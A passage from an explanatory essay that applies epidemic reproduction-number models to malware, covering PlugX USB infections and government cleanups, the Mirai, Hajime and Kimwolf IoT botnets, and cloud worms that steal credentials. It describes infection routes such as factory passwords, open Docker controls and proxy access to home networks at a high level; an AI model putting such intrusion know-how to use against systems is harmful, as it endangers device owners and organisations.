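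The uncertainty makes it nearly impossible to estimate a removal rate for PlugX. SecurityWeek reports 20,000 new infections a day. If the infected population was steady at 100,000, computers would have to lose the worm after five days on average. At 2.5 million, the average would be about four months. Some of the 20,000 may also be old infections at new addresses.

### Cleaning the computer and leaving the drive

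Whoever controlled the address could also send commands to the infected computers, and Sekoia worked out two ways to use this to remove the worm. The simpler one sends a self-delete command that the worm's makers had built in, which removes the worm from the computer but not from USB drives. The second sends a small program that cleans the computer and any infected drive plugged into it at the time, and puts the owner's files back in their usual place.

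Sekoia left the decision to national authorities. French authorities began a cleanup on July 18, 2024, and The Hacker News' *PlugX Malware* (2024) reported that about a hundred victims in France, Malta, Portugal, Croatia, Slovakia and Austria had already benefited. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that by that December, 34 countries had asked for the sinkhole's logs, 22 had expressed interest in active cleaning, and ten had carried it out. Those ten mostly used the simpler method. The server sent 59,475 cleaning messages to 5,539 addresses. Sekoia attributed the small number of addresses to the fact that the participating countries were not the most heavily infected and some had selected only particular networks.

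The American operation used the same server, with French help. In January 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks under nine court warrants. The first warrant dated from August 2024, and the last expired on January 3, 2025. At least 45,000 American IP addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, but for the reasons above, these figures don't show that the FBI reached less than a tenth of the infected computers.

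The FBI used only the self-delete command, so every infected drive stayed infected. An owner who later plugged one into a cleaned computer would find the files behind the same shortcut, and opening it would reinfect the computer. Neither cleaning method leaves anything on the computer to prevent reinfection. The drives are therefore a reservoir, and they can stay infected for years, because a drive in a drawer runs no antivirus software and never contacts a server. Stuxnet deleted itself from a drive after infecting three computers, but Sekoia describes no similar mechanism in PlugX.

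Computers without an internet connection form a second reservoir. They never contact the sinkhole, so Sekoia could neither count nor clean them, but people still move USB drives between them and connected computers.

Some of the cleanup figures suggest reinfection. In December 2024, nearly four months into the cleanup, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* described "a consistent rate of disinfection" and said that numerous American computers were still infected. A fixed set of infected computers should have run out much sooner. When Sekoia first took over the address, it received about 1,000 requests per second, or hundreds a day from each of roughly 100,000 addresses, so most computers in regular use would have received the command within days. The steady rate suggests that infected computers kept appearing. Some probably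 caught the worm from drives, but others may have belonged to people who rarely switch them on, and the affidavit gives no daily numbers that could distinguish these cases. In the ten-country cleanup, each address received nearly eleven messages on average, which could reflect reinfection, many computers behind one address, or messages that failed.

### What faster cleaning of computers achieves

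Suppose that computers stay infected for 300 days on average and contaminate a drive every 50 days, which makes 6 drives each. Drives stay infected for 500 days and infect 0.0015 computers a day, or 0.75 each. These are invented numbers, since nobody has measured the real ones. Call the two transmission rates a (computer to drive) and b (drive to computer), and the two removal rates $\gamma_C$ and $\gamma_D$. The carrier formula is then

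$$R_0 = \sqrt{\frac{a}{\gamma_C} \times \frac{b}{\gamma_D}} = \sqrt{6 \times 0.75} \approx 2.12$$

The product under the root, 4.5, is the round-trip factor, the number of computers that one infected computer infects through drives. If an agency triples the rate at which computers lose the worm, each infected computer contaminates only 2 drives and the round-trip factor is divided by 3, but R0 is divided by only √3, or about 1.73.

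| | Drives per computer | Computers per drive | Round-trip factor | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 2.12 |
| Computers cleaned three times faster | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.22 |
| Drives cleaned three times faster | 6 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.22 |
| Both cleaned three times faster | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

The square root arises because R0 counts growth per step, and the agency has sped up removal at only one of the two steps. This does not make cleaning computers any less effective. An analyst who divided 2.12 by 3 would get 0.71 and wrongly declare the outbreak finished. It would still be growing, with a doubling time of about two and a half years instead of eight months. To stop it by cleaning computers alone, the agency would have to multiply their removal rate by more than 4.5, which is R0 squared.

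A single sweep does worse because infected drives reinfect the cleaned computers. When this outbreak has 1,000 infected computers, it also has about 4,100 infected drives. If the agency cleaned every computer in one day and then stopped, the drives would infect about six computers the next day, and the number of infected computers would be back at 1,000 within eight months. Cleaning has to continue for as long as the drives stay infected, but the American warrants covered only about four months.

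### Whether to touch the drive

The second method could remedy this because it also cleans drives, but Aimé and Meslay call it "very intrusive". It rearranges folders and deletes files on the drive, including copies of documents that the worm had collected to steal. The drive may belong to a visitor or another company, and it may hold the only copy of a file. The FBI could test the self-delete command and tell a court that it affected no legitimate files, but it would be much harder to promise the same for thousands of unknown drives. Its warrant accordingly covered files on the computer and did not mention USB drives.

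But a drive that nobody cleans will go on infecting other people's computers. The second method reaches only drives that are plugged in when the computer contacts the server. PlugX infects a computer when someone opens an infected drive, and if the computer is online, it will probably contact the server while the drive is still plugged in. A server that cleaned continuously would therefore tend to reach the drives that were actively spreading the worm, and would mainly miss those in drawers and on isolated networks. This makes the case for cleaning drives stronger for a permanent service than for a short campaign, in which most of the computers cleaned were infected long ago and the drive responsible may be anywhere. The authorities ran short campaigns and mostly left drives alone, which seems reasonable given how little anyone knew about the benefit of cleaning them.

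### Still in circulation

Conficker was still turning up years after the sinkhole study. Researchers at the security firm Trend Micro expected it to last as long as organisations kept unsupported, unpatched systems on their networks (CyberScoop, 2017). Such systems are common in industry. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) describes ordinary malware deeply embedded in old Windows machines in industrial plants and critical infrastructure. Companies often find these infections only when they install network monitoring for the first time in years, and the machines are much harder to replace or patch than those in an office.

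Even a steady decline would leave some machines infected. From a million in September 2014, the number would fall to about 4,000 by mid-2026 at 37% a year, or about 45,000 at 23%. The true number could be higher, because the decline should slow as owners retire ordinary computers and a growing share of the remaining infections is on industrial machines that hardly anyone cleans.

The evidence on PlugX ends at the start of 2025, when the FBI's last warrant expired and many American computers were probably still infected. The worm had lost few hosts in the countries where it was most common, because those countries had not asked for a cleanup. It can keep spreading without an operator.

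Newer figures exist for Phorpiex, a botnet that spreads by USB drives, spam and shared folders. VPNCentral's *Phorpiex botnet keeps evolving as operators push ransomware, sextortion, and crypto-clipping malware* cites an estimate by the security company Bitsight of about 125,000 infections on an average day, and lists Iran, Uzbekistan, China, Kazakhstan and Pakistan as the most affected countries. The estimate probably counts infected machines active each day, not new infections. It does not separate USB infections from the rest. Like the Conficker and PlugX counts, it covers only computers, so the number of infected drives and how long they stay infected remain guesses.

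## Mirai and later botnets of cameras, routers and TV boxes

Mirai spread over the internet, without USB drives, to cameras, video recorders and home routers that still had their factory passwords. Its operators used the infected devices together to flood websites with traffic. Household devices rarely run antivirus software, but unplugging many of them clears the infection, so their removal rate is very different from that of a neglected office computer.

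### Who infects whom

*Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) uses the malware's source code to explain how it spread. An infected device contacted internet addresses at random. When another device answered, the infected one tried ten logins from a list of 62 factory username and password pairs. If one worked, it sent the address and login to a report server. The loader, a separate program run by the operators, then logged in and installed the malware.

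Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* calls Mirai a self-propagating worm, but strictly speaking, infected devices found new targets and a loader installed the malware on them. It makes more sense to treat the device that found the target as the infector, because the botnet grew as infected devices kept finding new targets. Treating the loader as the infector would make every device a seed and R0 zero. When the device that found the target is the infector, a matrix entry counts the class-i devices that one class-j device finds and the loader then infects.

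A shared loader still changes the model, which assumes that infected devices act independently. If the loader can handle 1,000 devices a minute and the botnet reports 2,000 vulnerable ones, doubling the number of infected devices doesn't speed up infection, so the botnet grows linearly instead of exponentially. Shutting down the loader would also cut every transmission rate to zero without cleaning any infected devices.

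The operators could also give the loader addresses they had found themselves. Those infections are seeds, although from outside they look like all the others. Mirai probably started this way. On August 1, 2016, a single server at an American hosting company scanned the internet for about two hours. About 40 minutes after it stopped, 834 devices began scanning within one minute, and 11,000 were infected within ten. This fairly steady rate of about 1,000 a minute is roughly what one would expect from a loader working through a list the server had compiled.

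Over the rest of the first twenty hours, new infections averaged only about 45 a minute. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that weak hardware, hit-or-miss password guessing or a bottleneck in the loader may explain why Mirai grew more slowly than older worms such as Code Red, which doubled every 37 minutes. The first two are more likely, because a loader that had just handled 1,000 infections a minute should have been able to handle 45. Most infected devices scanned at under 250 bytes per second, about 6,000 times slower than the Slammer worm.

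### Seven months of counts

Antonakakis and colleagues counted infections with a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses that no machine uses. Traffic arriving there comes mostly from scanning or mistakes, and Mirai's probes had an unusual feature that distinguished them from the rest. The telescope received these probes from 55.4 million addresses between July 2016 and February 2017. Home devices change address often, so counting addresses could count the same device more than once. The team therefore counted only the devices that were scanning at the start of each hour.

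Mirai infected 64,500 devices in its first twenty hours. It levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 during September 2016 and briefly reached 600,000 at the end of November. By late February 2017 it had shrunk to about 100,000.

These totals cover many botnets. On September 30, 2016 somebody published Mirai's source code, and other operators began running their own versions. The team found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. Mirai shut down rival malware on each device it infected, including other versions of Mirai, and later versions also closed the login service they had used to get in. When one version replaces another, the device is removed from one operator's botnet, but the total stays the same. The original botnet dominated until early October and then gave way to newer ones, so its removal rate must have been higher than the combined curve suggests.

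The later decline was concentrated in a few networks. Between September and February, the number of infected devices fell by 98.5% at Telefónica Colombia and by 90% at Vietnam's VNPT, which suggests that those providers intervened. Removal may therefore depend as much on a device's internet provider as on the kind of device it is.

The mix of device types is much less certain. The team looked up infected addresses in Censys, a service that catalogues devices on the internet, and identified the device in 31.5% of the responses. Mirai had switched off some of the services that would have identified the rest. The apparent mix also depends heavily on which service responded.

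| Service that responded | Routers | Cameras and video recorders | Unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted web pages | 6.3% | 36.8% | 56.4% |
| Telnet (remote login) | 17.4% | 9.4% | 73.1% |
| File transfer | 49.5% | 0.4% | 49.0% |

One device can appear in several rows, so the rows cannot be added up. They show that routers, cameras and recorders were all common, but not which was the most common.

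### A variant for a new class of router

On November 26, 2016, a Mirai variant appeared that attacked home routers through the service internet providers use to configure them remotely. It did not need a factory password, so it could infect routers that had been safe from Mirai. The number of infected devices doubled within days to its peak of 600,000. Seven of the ten most infected networks dropped in rank as European providers such as Eircom and TalkTalk moved up. Customers of Deutsche Telekom lost their connections.

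The model handles this neatly because Mirai chose its targets at random. Whatever kind of device is scanning, it comes across cameras and routers in the same proportions. Each matrix entry is therefore a product,

$$K_{ij} = p_i \, s_j$$

where $s_j$ is the number of addresses that a class-j device tries before removal, and $p_i$ is the chance that any one try leads to the infection of a class-i device. The largest eigenvalue of such a matrix is simply the sum of its diagonal entries:

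$$R_0 = p_1 s_1 + p_2 s_2 + \dots$$

If an infected camera infects three other cameras on average and an infected router infects one other router, then R0 is 4. For the newly vulnerable routers, $p_i$ was zero until the November variant made it positive, which raised R0 by the average number of other such routers that an infected one infects. The mix of new infections also settles in a single generation, because it depends only on the $p_i$ and not on which devices are scanning.

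The record partly fits the model. Antonakakis and colleagues found that the mix of networks and manufacturers was stable except in two periods, the rapid growth of September and the arrival of the router variant. Under random scanning, growth alone should not have changed the mix of new infections, but the operators were adding credentials to the list during September, which changed $p_i$ for some devices. The stable mix after that supports the model less than it seems to, because a botnet that has already infected most of the devices it can reach will also have a stable mix.

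By December 10, infections on the European networks had fallen back. Deutsche Telekom updated its customers' routers remotely soon after the attack, but the decline still took a while, possibly because the update took effect only after a reboot. The routers were both infected and cleaned quickly, so a single removal rate for all of Mirai's victims would fit neither the routers nor the cameras.

### Rebooting and reinfection

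Mirai ran only in a device's memory, so a reboot removed it but left the weak password in place. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, infected seven household devices in a laboratory and found that rebooting removed Mirai from all of them. Once the devices were back online, Mirai reinfected six within an hour, taking about twenty minutes on average and less than two for a router. The seventh, a camera, blocked all logins for half an hour after a wrong password.

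The same team ran an experiment with a European internet provider. Between November 2017 and April 2018, the provider randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to three groups. It quarantined the first group, whose members could reach only 41 approved websites and saw a page explaining how to remove the infection. It emailed the same advice to the second group and told the third, a control group, nothing for two weeks. The team also followed customers of the provider's business service and budget brand, who received no warnings.

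| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Control | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Budget brand, no warning | 61 | 74% | 51 hours |
| Business service, no warning | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

Quarantining customers worked, but emailing them made no detectable difference. About a third of the quarantined customers said they had run a virus scanner on their PC, which does not remove malware from a camera, but around 40% also disconnected a device. Clean-up may have been slow among businesses because equipment that runs all day, such as an office camera, gets fewer accidental reboots. About half of the cameras and recorders were still infected after 14 days, compared with a fifth of the routers and storage drives, but the samples were too small to rule out chance (p = 0.1).

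Surprisingly many customers got rid of Mirai without being warned and stayed clean. The team counted a customer as clean only if no sign of infection appeared in the following three weeks. Of 97 customers quarantined in an earlier part of the study, only five were reinfected with Mirai over five months. The laboratory results suggest that a device that had only been rebooted should have been reinfected the same day.

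Some customers probably unplugged the device for good, or reset their router in a way that closed it to outside connections. That cannot explain the result in the control group, whose members didn't know that anything was wrong. Some of their devices may have been exposed only briefly, like a storage drive that someone takes to a friend's house. Çetin and colleagues considered several explanations and found none satisfactory. Modellers therefore don't know whether to treat a cleaned device as susceptible again, as it was in the laboratory, or as nearly immune.

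Their data also count against a constant removal rate. With a constant rate and a median of 66 hours, only 1% of the control group's infections would have disappeared within an hour, and 3% would have lasted more than 14 days. Instead, 37% disappeared within an hour and 26% lasted more than 14 days.

### Turnover in Hajime

Hajime, a botnet from the same period, shows more closely how quickly such devices come and go. It had no central loader. An infected device broke into the next one and supplied the malware itself, so devices infected each other directly. Hajime never attacked anyone, and its author claimed to be securing devices.

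Each infected device also generated its own cryptographic key and sent it to any other member that connected. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues, in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, used these keys to track individual infections for four months in 2018, which avoids the problem of changing internet addresses. About 40,000 devices were active at any one time, yet the team collected 10.5 million keys. A device gets a new key when it is reinfected after a reboot or when the botnet updates its main program, so there were far fewer devices than keys.

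During ten days in March without such an update, the median infection lasted 5.6 hours. With that median and a constant removal rate, about 5% of infections would have lasted more than a day, but 18% did. As with Mirai, many infections ended quickly and a minority lasted far longer.

Hajime ran on five types of processor, and the team could tell which type most devices had. Devices with one type, common in routers, made up 74% of the botnet, and devices with the three ARM types together made up 14%. The published infection lifetimes are for the whole botnet and for particular countries, not for each processor type, so the removal rate for each type can only be guessed. Infections were shorter in the United States, where most infected devices had an ARM processor, than in Brazil, where nearly all had the router type. The ARM devices may therefore have lost the infection faster, but the two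 countries differ in many other ways.

On March 24, 2018, Hajime's operator released an attack on MikroTik routers, and most of the botnet picked it up at midnight. MikroTik routers rose from 0.8% of the devices checked the day before the release to 80% the day after. The number of active devices only about doubled, so 80% probably overstates their share at any one moment. By mid-April the median lifetime had risen to 6.9 hours. Herwig and colleagues conclude that the new routers stayed infected for longer. But on March 26 the operator also released an update that let Hajime survive a reboot, which could also have raised the median.

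The night of the release also allows a rough measurement of transmission between classes of device, which is rare in these records. Hardly any MikroTik routers had Hajime beforehand, so other kinds of device must have infected the first ones. The average number of active devices rose from about 43,000 in the last hour of March 24 to 71,000 in the next hour, or about two new infections for every three devices already in the botnet. Newly infected routers must have caused some of these infections, so the rate from other devices to MikroTik routers was somewhat lower. Growth slowed as vulnerable routers ran short, and the botnet peaked at about 93,000 devices within a day.

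Hajime's matrix should differ from Mirai's. Devices with every type of processor tried factory passwords, but the operator gave most other attacks only to particular types. For example, only devices with the router type of processor attacked MikroTik routers. The simple sum for R0 therefore doesn't work, and an estimate would need separate entries for spread within and between classes.

### From growth to R0

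Antonakakis and colleagues put Mirai's initial doubling time at 75 to 76 minutes, which gives

$$r = \frac{\ln 2}{1.25 \text{ hours}} \approx 0.55 \text{ per hour}$$

The one-class formula (1 plus r times the mean infectious period) gives an R0 of about 14 if a device stays infectious for one day on average and about 68 if it stays infectious for five days. Both values fit the same growth curve, so growth alone cannot determine R0.

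The published doubling time of 75 minutes is doubtful. It may simply be the average for growth from one device to 64,500 in twenty hours, which takes about sixteen doublings. But Mirai did not start from one device. It had 834 after a minute and 11,000 after ten, and most of those were probably seeds. If the 11,000 had doubled every 75 minutes, they would have passed 64,500 in a little over three hours. They took nearly twenty, which means a doubling time of 7.8 hours.

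| Doubling time | R0 if infectious for 8 hours | For 1 day | For 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 minutes (starting from one device) | 5.4 | 14 | 68 |
| 3.2 hours (starting from 834) | 2.7 | 6.2 | 27 |
| 7.8 hours (starting from 11,000) | 1.7 | 3.1 | 12 |

Hajime's median lifetime would imply a mean of eight hours if the removal rate were constant. Five days is close to the mean for the provider's control group. A rough calculation from the published points on that group's curve gives a mean of about five and a half days, even if every remaining infection had ended on day 14.

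The shorter infectious periods are probably better for estimating R0. The provider study could not distinguish a device that stayed infected for a week from one that was rebooted every evening and caught Mirai again within minutes. Reinfection took only twenty minutes on average because so many infected devices were scanning. With a hundredth as many, it would have taken more than a day. R0 describes spread when almost no devices are infected, so the infectious period used to estimate it should end at the first reboot.

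Uneven lifetimes have the opposite effect, raising the estimate of R0. Suppose that half of all infections last an average of one hour and the other half an average of ten days. The mean is still five days, but with a 75-minute doubling time R0 is 99 instead of 68. The long infections eventually cause many others, but most of those come too late to affect early growth.

Even the lowest value in the table is well above 1, which seems to conflict with a later finding. Griffioen's *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* draws on 7,500 decoy devices and 300 million attempted infections, and concludes that Mirai and its variants would die out if their operators stopped adding devices themselves. Both results can be right, because Mirai began among devices that were almost all clean and open, whereas later variants had to compete with rivals that had already taken some devices, and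 providers had fixed others. When a botnet's size is steady, one new infection replaces each one that ends, so if the operators add a tenth of the new infections themselves, each infected device infects an average of only 0.9 others.

R0 may also have been lower from the start than the table suggests. The calculation from 11,000 devices leaves out the seeds of the first ten minutes, but the operators may have kept adding more throughout the day. The telescope recorded which devices were scanning, but not how the loader had found them.

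### Getting behind the home router

Mirai's random scanning could reach only devices that were open to the internet. Most home routers block connections from outside, which protects the devices behind them. A Windows program that appeared in 2017 could get past this barrier by searching an infected PC's local network for vulnerable devices and installing Mirai on them. Mirai on a camera could not infect the PC in return, so the Windows program could add victims but not raise R0.

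Kimwolf, a botnet of Android TV boxes, used a much larger opening. Its operators also run Aisuru, which had been infecting household devices since August 2024. They turned to TV boxes around August 2025, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. They reached the boxes through residential proxy services, which rent out home internet connections. Software on a device inside the home relays a customer's traffic, so the traffic seems to come from that home.

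KrebsOnSecurity (2026) describes the weakness, which Benjamin Brundage of the security firm Synthient investigated. Many of the largest proxy services did not properly stop customers from sending requests to other devices in the same home, so an attacker could rent a connection and explore the home network. Many cheap TV boxes accept commands from anyone on that network because the manufacturer left a debugging tool switched on without a password. *Kimwolf Android botnet infects over 2M devices via residential proxies*, from Cybersecurity Help, reports that at least 67% of the infected devices were unprotected in this way by default. Synthient's researchers suspect that many also came with proxy software already installed, in which case the attacker entered the network through the same box that was then infected.

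Synthient's *a broken system fueling botnets* puts Kimwolf at 2 million or more devices after several months of growth. That is over three times Mirai's peak, though the two counts come from different methods. Researchers saw about 12 million internet addresses a week, mainly in Vietnam, Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia, so counting addresses would have overstated the botnet's size about sixfold. Growth seems to have been fastest towards the end of 2025. Security Affairs' *Kimwolf botnet leverages residential proxies to hijack 2M+ Android devices* describes rapid growth over two months and links many infections to connections rented from IPIDEA, a Chinese proxy company.

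It is doubtful that one TV box infected another. The newest version of Kimwolf, which Unit 42 found on February 3, 2026, contains no code for scanning or breaking into other devices. Separate loaders do that, and the infected boxes only carry out attacks and relay traffic. Devices infected with Mirai at least found the next victims. If Kimwolf's boxes neither find nor infect other devices, their column in the matrix is all zeros, R0 is zero, and all infections by this version are seeds.

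The relaying could provide a link back if the operators use an infected box to reach and infect other devices on its home network. But the box and any devices infected through it give access only to that one network, so the chain ends when the home runs out of vulnerable devices. An infected box that somebody moves to another home could start a new chain, though probably not often enough to sustain the botnet. A company network offers more targets. A later KrebsOnSecurity article (2026) quotes a researcher's warning that attackers can choose a proxy inside a particular company and move from there to other devices.

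This makes the proxy services the obvious place to intervene. On December 27, 2025, IPIDEA blocked access to its proxies' local networks, which closed that route to all the homes behind them at once. The block did not remove the malware from infected TV boxes, and PCrisk's *Kimwolf's Rapid Rise To Botnet Supremacy* reports that researchers then saw Kimwolf rebuilding through other proxy services. Owners could remove the infection themselves, but Synthient advises wiping or destroying the box, which is much more demanding than a reboot.

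The authorities targeted the control servers instead. Takedowns disrupted Kimwolf twice in December 2025. On March 19, 2026, the U.S. Justice Department and its partners seized servers used by Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets, and an arrest followed in May. But Kimwolf's new version had been running since February (Bada 2026, *Boîtiers Android TV*). It looks up its control servers through records on the Ethereum blockchain, which nobody can seize like an ordinary domain name, and if that fails, it uses the anonymity network Tor.

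In August 2026, Unit 42 still described Kimwolf as a large botnet but gave no count of infected boxes after the March seizure. Mirai's published code also remains in use. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet ‘Evooo1Bot’ Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026), published that same August, describes a new botnet built on this code that turns infected devices into lasting proxies. If those proxies also expose the networks around them, they could give other attackers the kind of access that Kimwolf's operators had to rent.

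## Cryptomining worms that steal cloud credentials

Kimwolf's operators had to rent access to home networks, but criminals who break into a cloud server often find passwords and keys on it that let them into the next victim's systems. Since 2020, several groups have used worms that infect badly secured cloud servers, mine cryptocurrency on them and copy any keys stored there. Those keys can keep working long after the owner has cleaned the server.

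### Servers, clusters and accounts

Much cloud software runs in containers, which are packages containing an application and everything it needs to run. Docker runs containers on a single server, and Kubernetes coordinates them across a group of servers called a cluster. Administrators can open Docker's controls to the network. Unit 42 notes that these controls then have no password by default, so anyone who finds them can take over the server.

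Customers use a cloud account to rent servers and storage from a company such as Amazon. The account behaves like a host, although it is not a machine, if "infected" means that someone other than the customer holds a working key to it.

| Host class | Catches the infection through | Can pass it to | Recovers when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed servers | Scans by infected servers, stolen logins | Servers, clusters, accounts | The owner rebuilds the server |
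| Clusters | One infected container, exposed controls | Servers, accounts | The owner rebuilds every machine in it |
| Cloud accounts | Theft of a key | Servers the account controls | The owner revokes the key |

Servers hold keys because the programs on them need to use other services, such as storage or email. A worm on the server can copy those keys and send them to its operator. A powerful key lets the operator read data, run programs on the account's existing servers or start new ones. Unlike anything an operator can do with USB drives or cameras, starting new servers adds hosts to the population, which the standard model treats as fixed.

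Nobody has measured how often worms find a working cloud key on an infected server. Scans of container images, the templates from which containers start, give a rough guide. According to The Hacker News' *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), the security company GitGuardian scanned images in registries that their owners had left open by mistake. It found secrets in 18% of the images, and 15% of the secrets were still valid. If the valid secrets were spread evenly, about 3% of the images would contain one, but many of these secrets would open something other than a cloud account. The scan would also miss keys that servers receive after the container starts.

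### TeamTNT and the decoy keys

In August 2020 Cado Security's *Team TNT* described the first worm the firm had seen that stole keys to Amazon's cloud. It searched the internet for open Docker servers, installed itself in a new container on each and began mining the cryptocurrency Monero. It also sent any Amazon keys it found to a server run by TeamTNT, the group behind the worm. The theft took very little code, because Amazon's command-line tool keeps its keys in an unencrypted file.

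Cado found 119 infected systems on the statistics page of a mining pool, a service that combines the work of many computers and splits the proceeds. Some were Kubernetes clusters and others were software build servers. The count is a minimum because the group used more than one pool and a machine that failed to mine would not appear. The two Monero wallets linked to these attacks had received about $300.

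To see whether the group used what it stole, Cado sent the collecting server decoy Amazon keys, which alert their creator when anyone tries them. Nobody had tried them by the time Cado published, so Cado inferred that the group either sorted through keys by hand or had broken automation. The test probably lasted only a few days, because Cado saw the worm spreading over a weekend and published on the Monday.

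TeamTNT was therefore stealing account keys from servers, but nobody had yet seen those keys used to infect an account, so the matrix entry for accounts infected per server could still have been zero. *A cryptomining worm that steals AWS credentials* (2020), a memo from the EU institutions' security team, CERT-EU, lists among its key points that the worm used stolen keys to breach other cloud services. However, its only cited source for the worm is Cado's report, which contains no such case.

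TeamTNT kept adding ways to take over servers and find keys. In September 2020 it began installing Weave Scope, a legitimate monitoring tool that gave it control of a victim's containers without further malware (Bisson, 2020). By January 2021 its worm also stole Docker logins and looked for Amazon keys in two more places, according to *TeamTNT botnet now steals Docker API and AWS credentials* (Paganini, 2021). The stolen logins could open password-protected servers to the worm, which would enlarge the model's susceptible population.

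Trend Micro's *TeamTNT Targets Kubernetes, Nearly 50,000 IPs Compromised in Worm-like Attack* reports the largest count, using data from the group's own servers for March to May 2021. Comparing it with the 119 systems counted nine months earlier doesn't give a growth rate, because the 119 are miners in a single pool and the 50,000 are internet addresses.

Many of the 50,000 may also never have spread the infection further. In the script that Trend Micro analysed, the attackers' program moved through a cluster and put a miner in each container it could reach, but apparently did not install the program that looked for further targets. Trend Micro also saw the group exploit several addresses repeatedly, either because owners had cleaned the machines and left them open or because the attackers hit machines they already controlled.

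Attacks by other intruders are better evidence that stolen credentials can give access to cloud accounts. Techzine's *Kubernetes attack surface explodes* describes intruders who broke into clusters, took cloud keys from them and moved on to the underlying cloud accounts. It doesn't give the share of clusters where this worked, so we know only that the matrix entry is above zero.

### TeamPCP and the 60,000 servers

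A group called TeamPCP attacked the same kinds of server in December 2025, in a campaign known as PCPcat. Morag (2026), in *TeamPCP, An Emerging Force in the Cloud Native and Ransomware Landscape*, credits other researchers for the widely quoted figure of at least 60,000 compromised servers. The figure appears to come from the researcher Mario Candela, who found that the attackers had tested more than 91,000 servers in about 33 hours and compromised 59,128 of them, according to Underhill (2025) in *59K Servers Hacked in 48 Hours*. HEAL Security reports that analysts at the security company Beelzebub discovered the operation through their decoy Docker servers and then examined its control server.

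Those 59,128 were web servers with a newly disclosed flaw in Next.js, a popular tool for building websites. Morag counted 185 servers in the part of the campaign that attacked exposed Docker controls, so using 60,000 as the number of infected container servers would greatly overstate it. It is also unclear how many of the web servers could spread the worm, because the attackers' script took keys from a server before it tried to install anything lasting, and Candela's figure doesn't separate servers that lost their keys from servers that joined the botnet.

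The speed of the campaign suggests that few of the infected servers helped it spread. According to HEAL Security, PCPcat tested targets in batches of 2,000, one batch every 30 to 60 minutes. At that pace, a single scanner would test between 66,000 and 132,000 targets in 33 hours, and the reported total was 91,000. TeamPCP's main script installed scanners on the servers it took over, and a hundred of them working at the same pace would have tested millions. Most of the victims in those 33 hours were therefore probably seeds, infected from one or a few machines. Alternatively, the control server, which handed out the targets, may have been a bottleneck like Mirai's loader. In either case, the 59,128 infections are almost no use for estimating R0.

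Morag found that when the script detected Kubernetes, it installed itself in every container it could reach, then placed a copy on each machine in the cluster. Because the malware spreads so much faster within a cluster than between clusters, it makes sense to count the whole cluster as one host.

Removal also seems to affect a whole cluster at once. In *New Intelligence Links TeamPCP to ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2026) tie the group to attacks going back to 2020, including a 2025 botnet made of clusters that run the AI software Ray, though they can't say whether the same people were involved throughout. In one case, the attackers' remote connections began on September 21 and 26, 2025 and lasted 42 and 37 days, until November 2. That day, all of one victim's connections to another of the attackers' servers ended at the same time. These are rare examples of removal times for cloud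 machines, but they come from very few victims, and Lumelsky and Elbaz don't explain what ended the connections.

PCPcat's script registered itself as a system service, so it started again with the machine, and a reboot would not have helped most victims. Mirai, by contrast, disappeared when its host lost power. Morag advises owners to rebuild the machines and the cluster and to replace every secret. In March 2026, TeamPCP moved on to attacking software packages.

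### PCPJack and eviction

On April 28, 2026, researchers found PCPJack, a worm that first looks for TeamPCP's programs and containers, removes them and then installs itself. SentinelLABS's *PCPJack* describes how the worm reports to its operator whether it succeeded, in a field named "PCP replaced". SentinelLABS suspects that a former member of TeamPCP is behind the worm but has no firm evidence. Unlike TeamPCP, PCPJack doesn't mine cryptocurrency. It collects keys, probably for spam, fraud or resale.

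When the worm scans the internet, it installs itself on open Docker servers, Ray clusters and Redis databases. It takes keys from open Kubernetes controls and MongoDB databases without installing itself there. These systems don't pass on copies of the worm, but it can use a key taken from one of them to infect an account. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10608* describes a separate campaign that collected keys from at least 766 servers through the same Next.js flaw that PCPcat used.

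PCPJack also turns some stolen credentials into new infections without human help. It takes the login keys it finds on a server, tries them on other machines the server has connected to, and installs itself wherever they work. SentinelLABS describes no similar step for cloud accounts. The worm sends cloud account keys to its operator, and any further use of them depends on people.

Each infected machine works through its own portion of a public list of websites, so the rate of attack can grow with the number of infected machines, as the model requires. But each machine searches the victim's internal network only once, so transmission there comes in a burst soon after infection, not at the constant rate the model assumes. Cleaning the server a week later would therefore prevent very little of that transmission.

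No public count of PCPJack infections exists. *PCPJack Hijacked 230 AWS, GCP, and Azure Servers*, a report by the security firm Hunt.io, describes files the firm found in an unprotected directory on a control server that SentinelLABS had linked to the worm. The files show that in March 2026 somebody installed mail-relay software on 230 compromised cloud servers in a single run. Hunt.io has only moderate confidence in the connection to PCPJack because it rests mainly on the shared control server. The operator already controlled all 230 machines, so the figure is a minimum for the size of the botnet and does not measure its growth.

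When a rival worm evicts TeamPCP from a server, the eviction counts as removal for TeamPCP, but the server can still spread the rival, as when one version of Mirai replaced another. Suppose that each server infected by the older worm infects 0.06 others a day, and that owners clean their servers after 40 days on average. The worm's reproduction number is 0.06 × 40 = 2.4. If a rival also evicts it after 20 days on average, the two removal rates add up to 0.025 + 0.05 = 0.075 per day, and the reproduction number drops to 0.06/0.075 = 0.8. The older worm then dies out even though owners haven't cleaned any extra servers, which would look like a successful clean-up to someone who tracked only that worm.

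These numbers are invented, and a real eviction rate would rise as the rival spreads rather than stay constant. PCPJack's operator receives the data needed to measure that rate, but nobody has published them. After eviction, TeamPCP still has its copies of the stolen keys and PCPJack has made its own, so both have access to the account behind the server.

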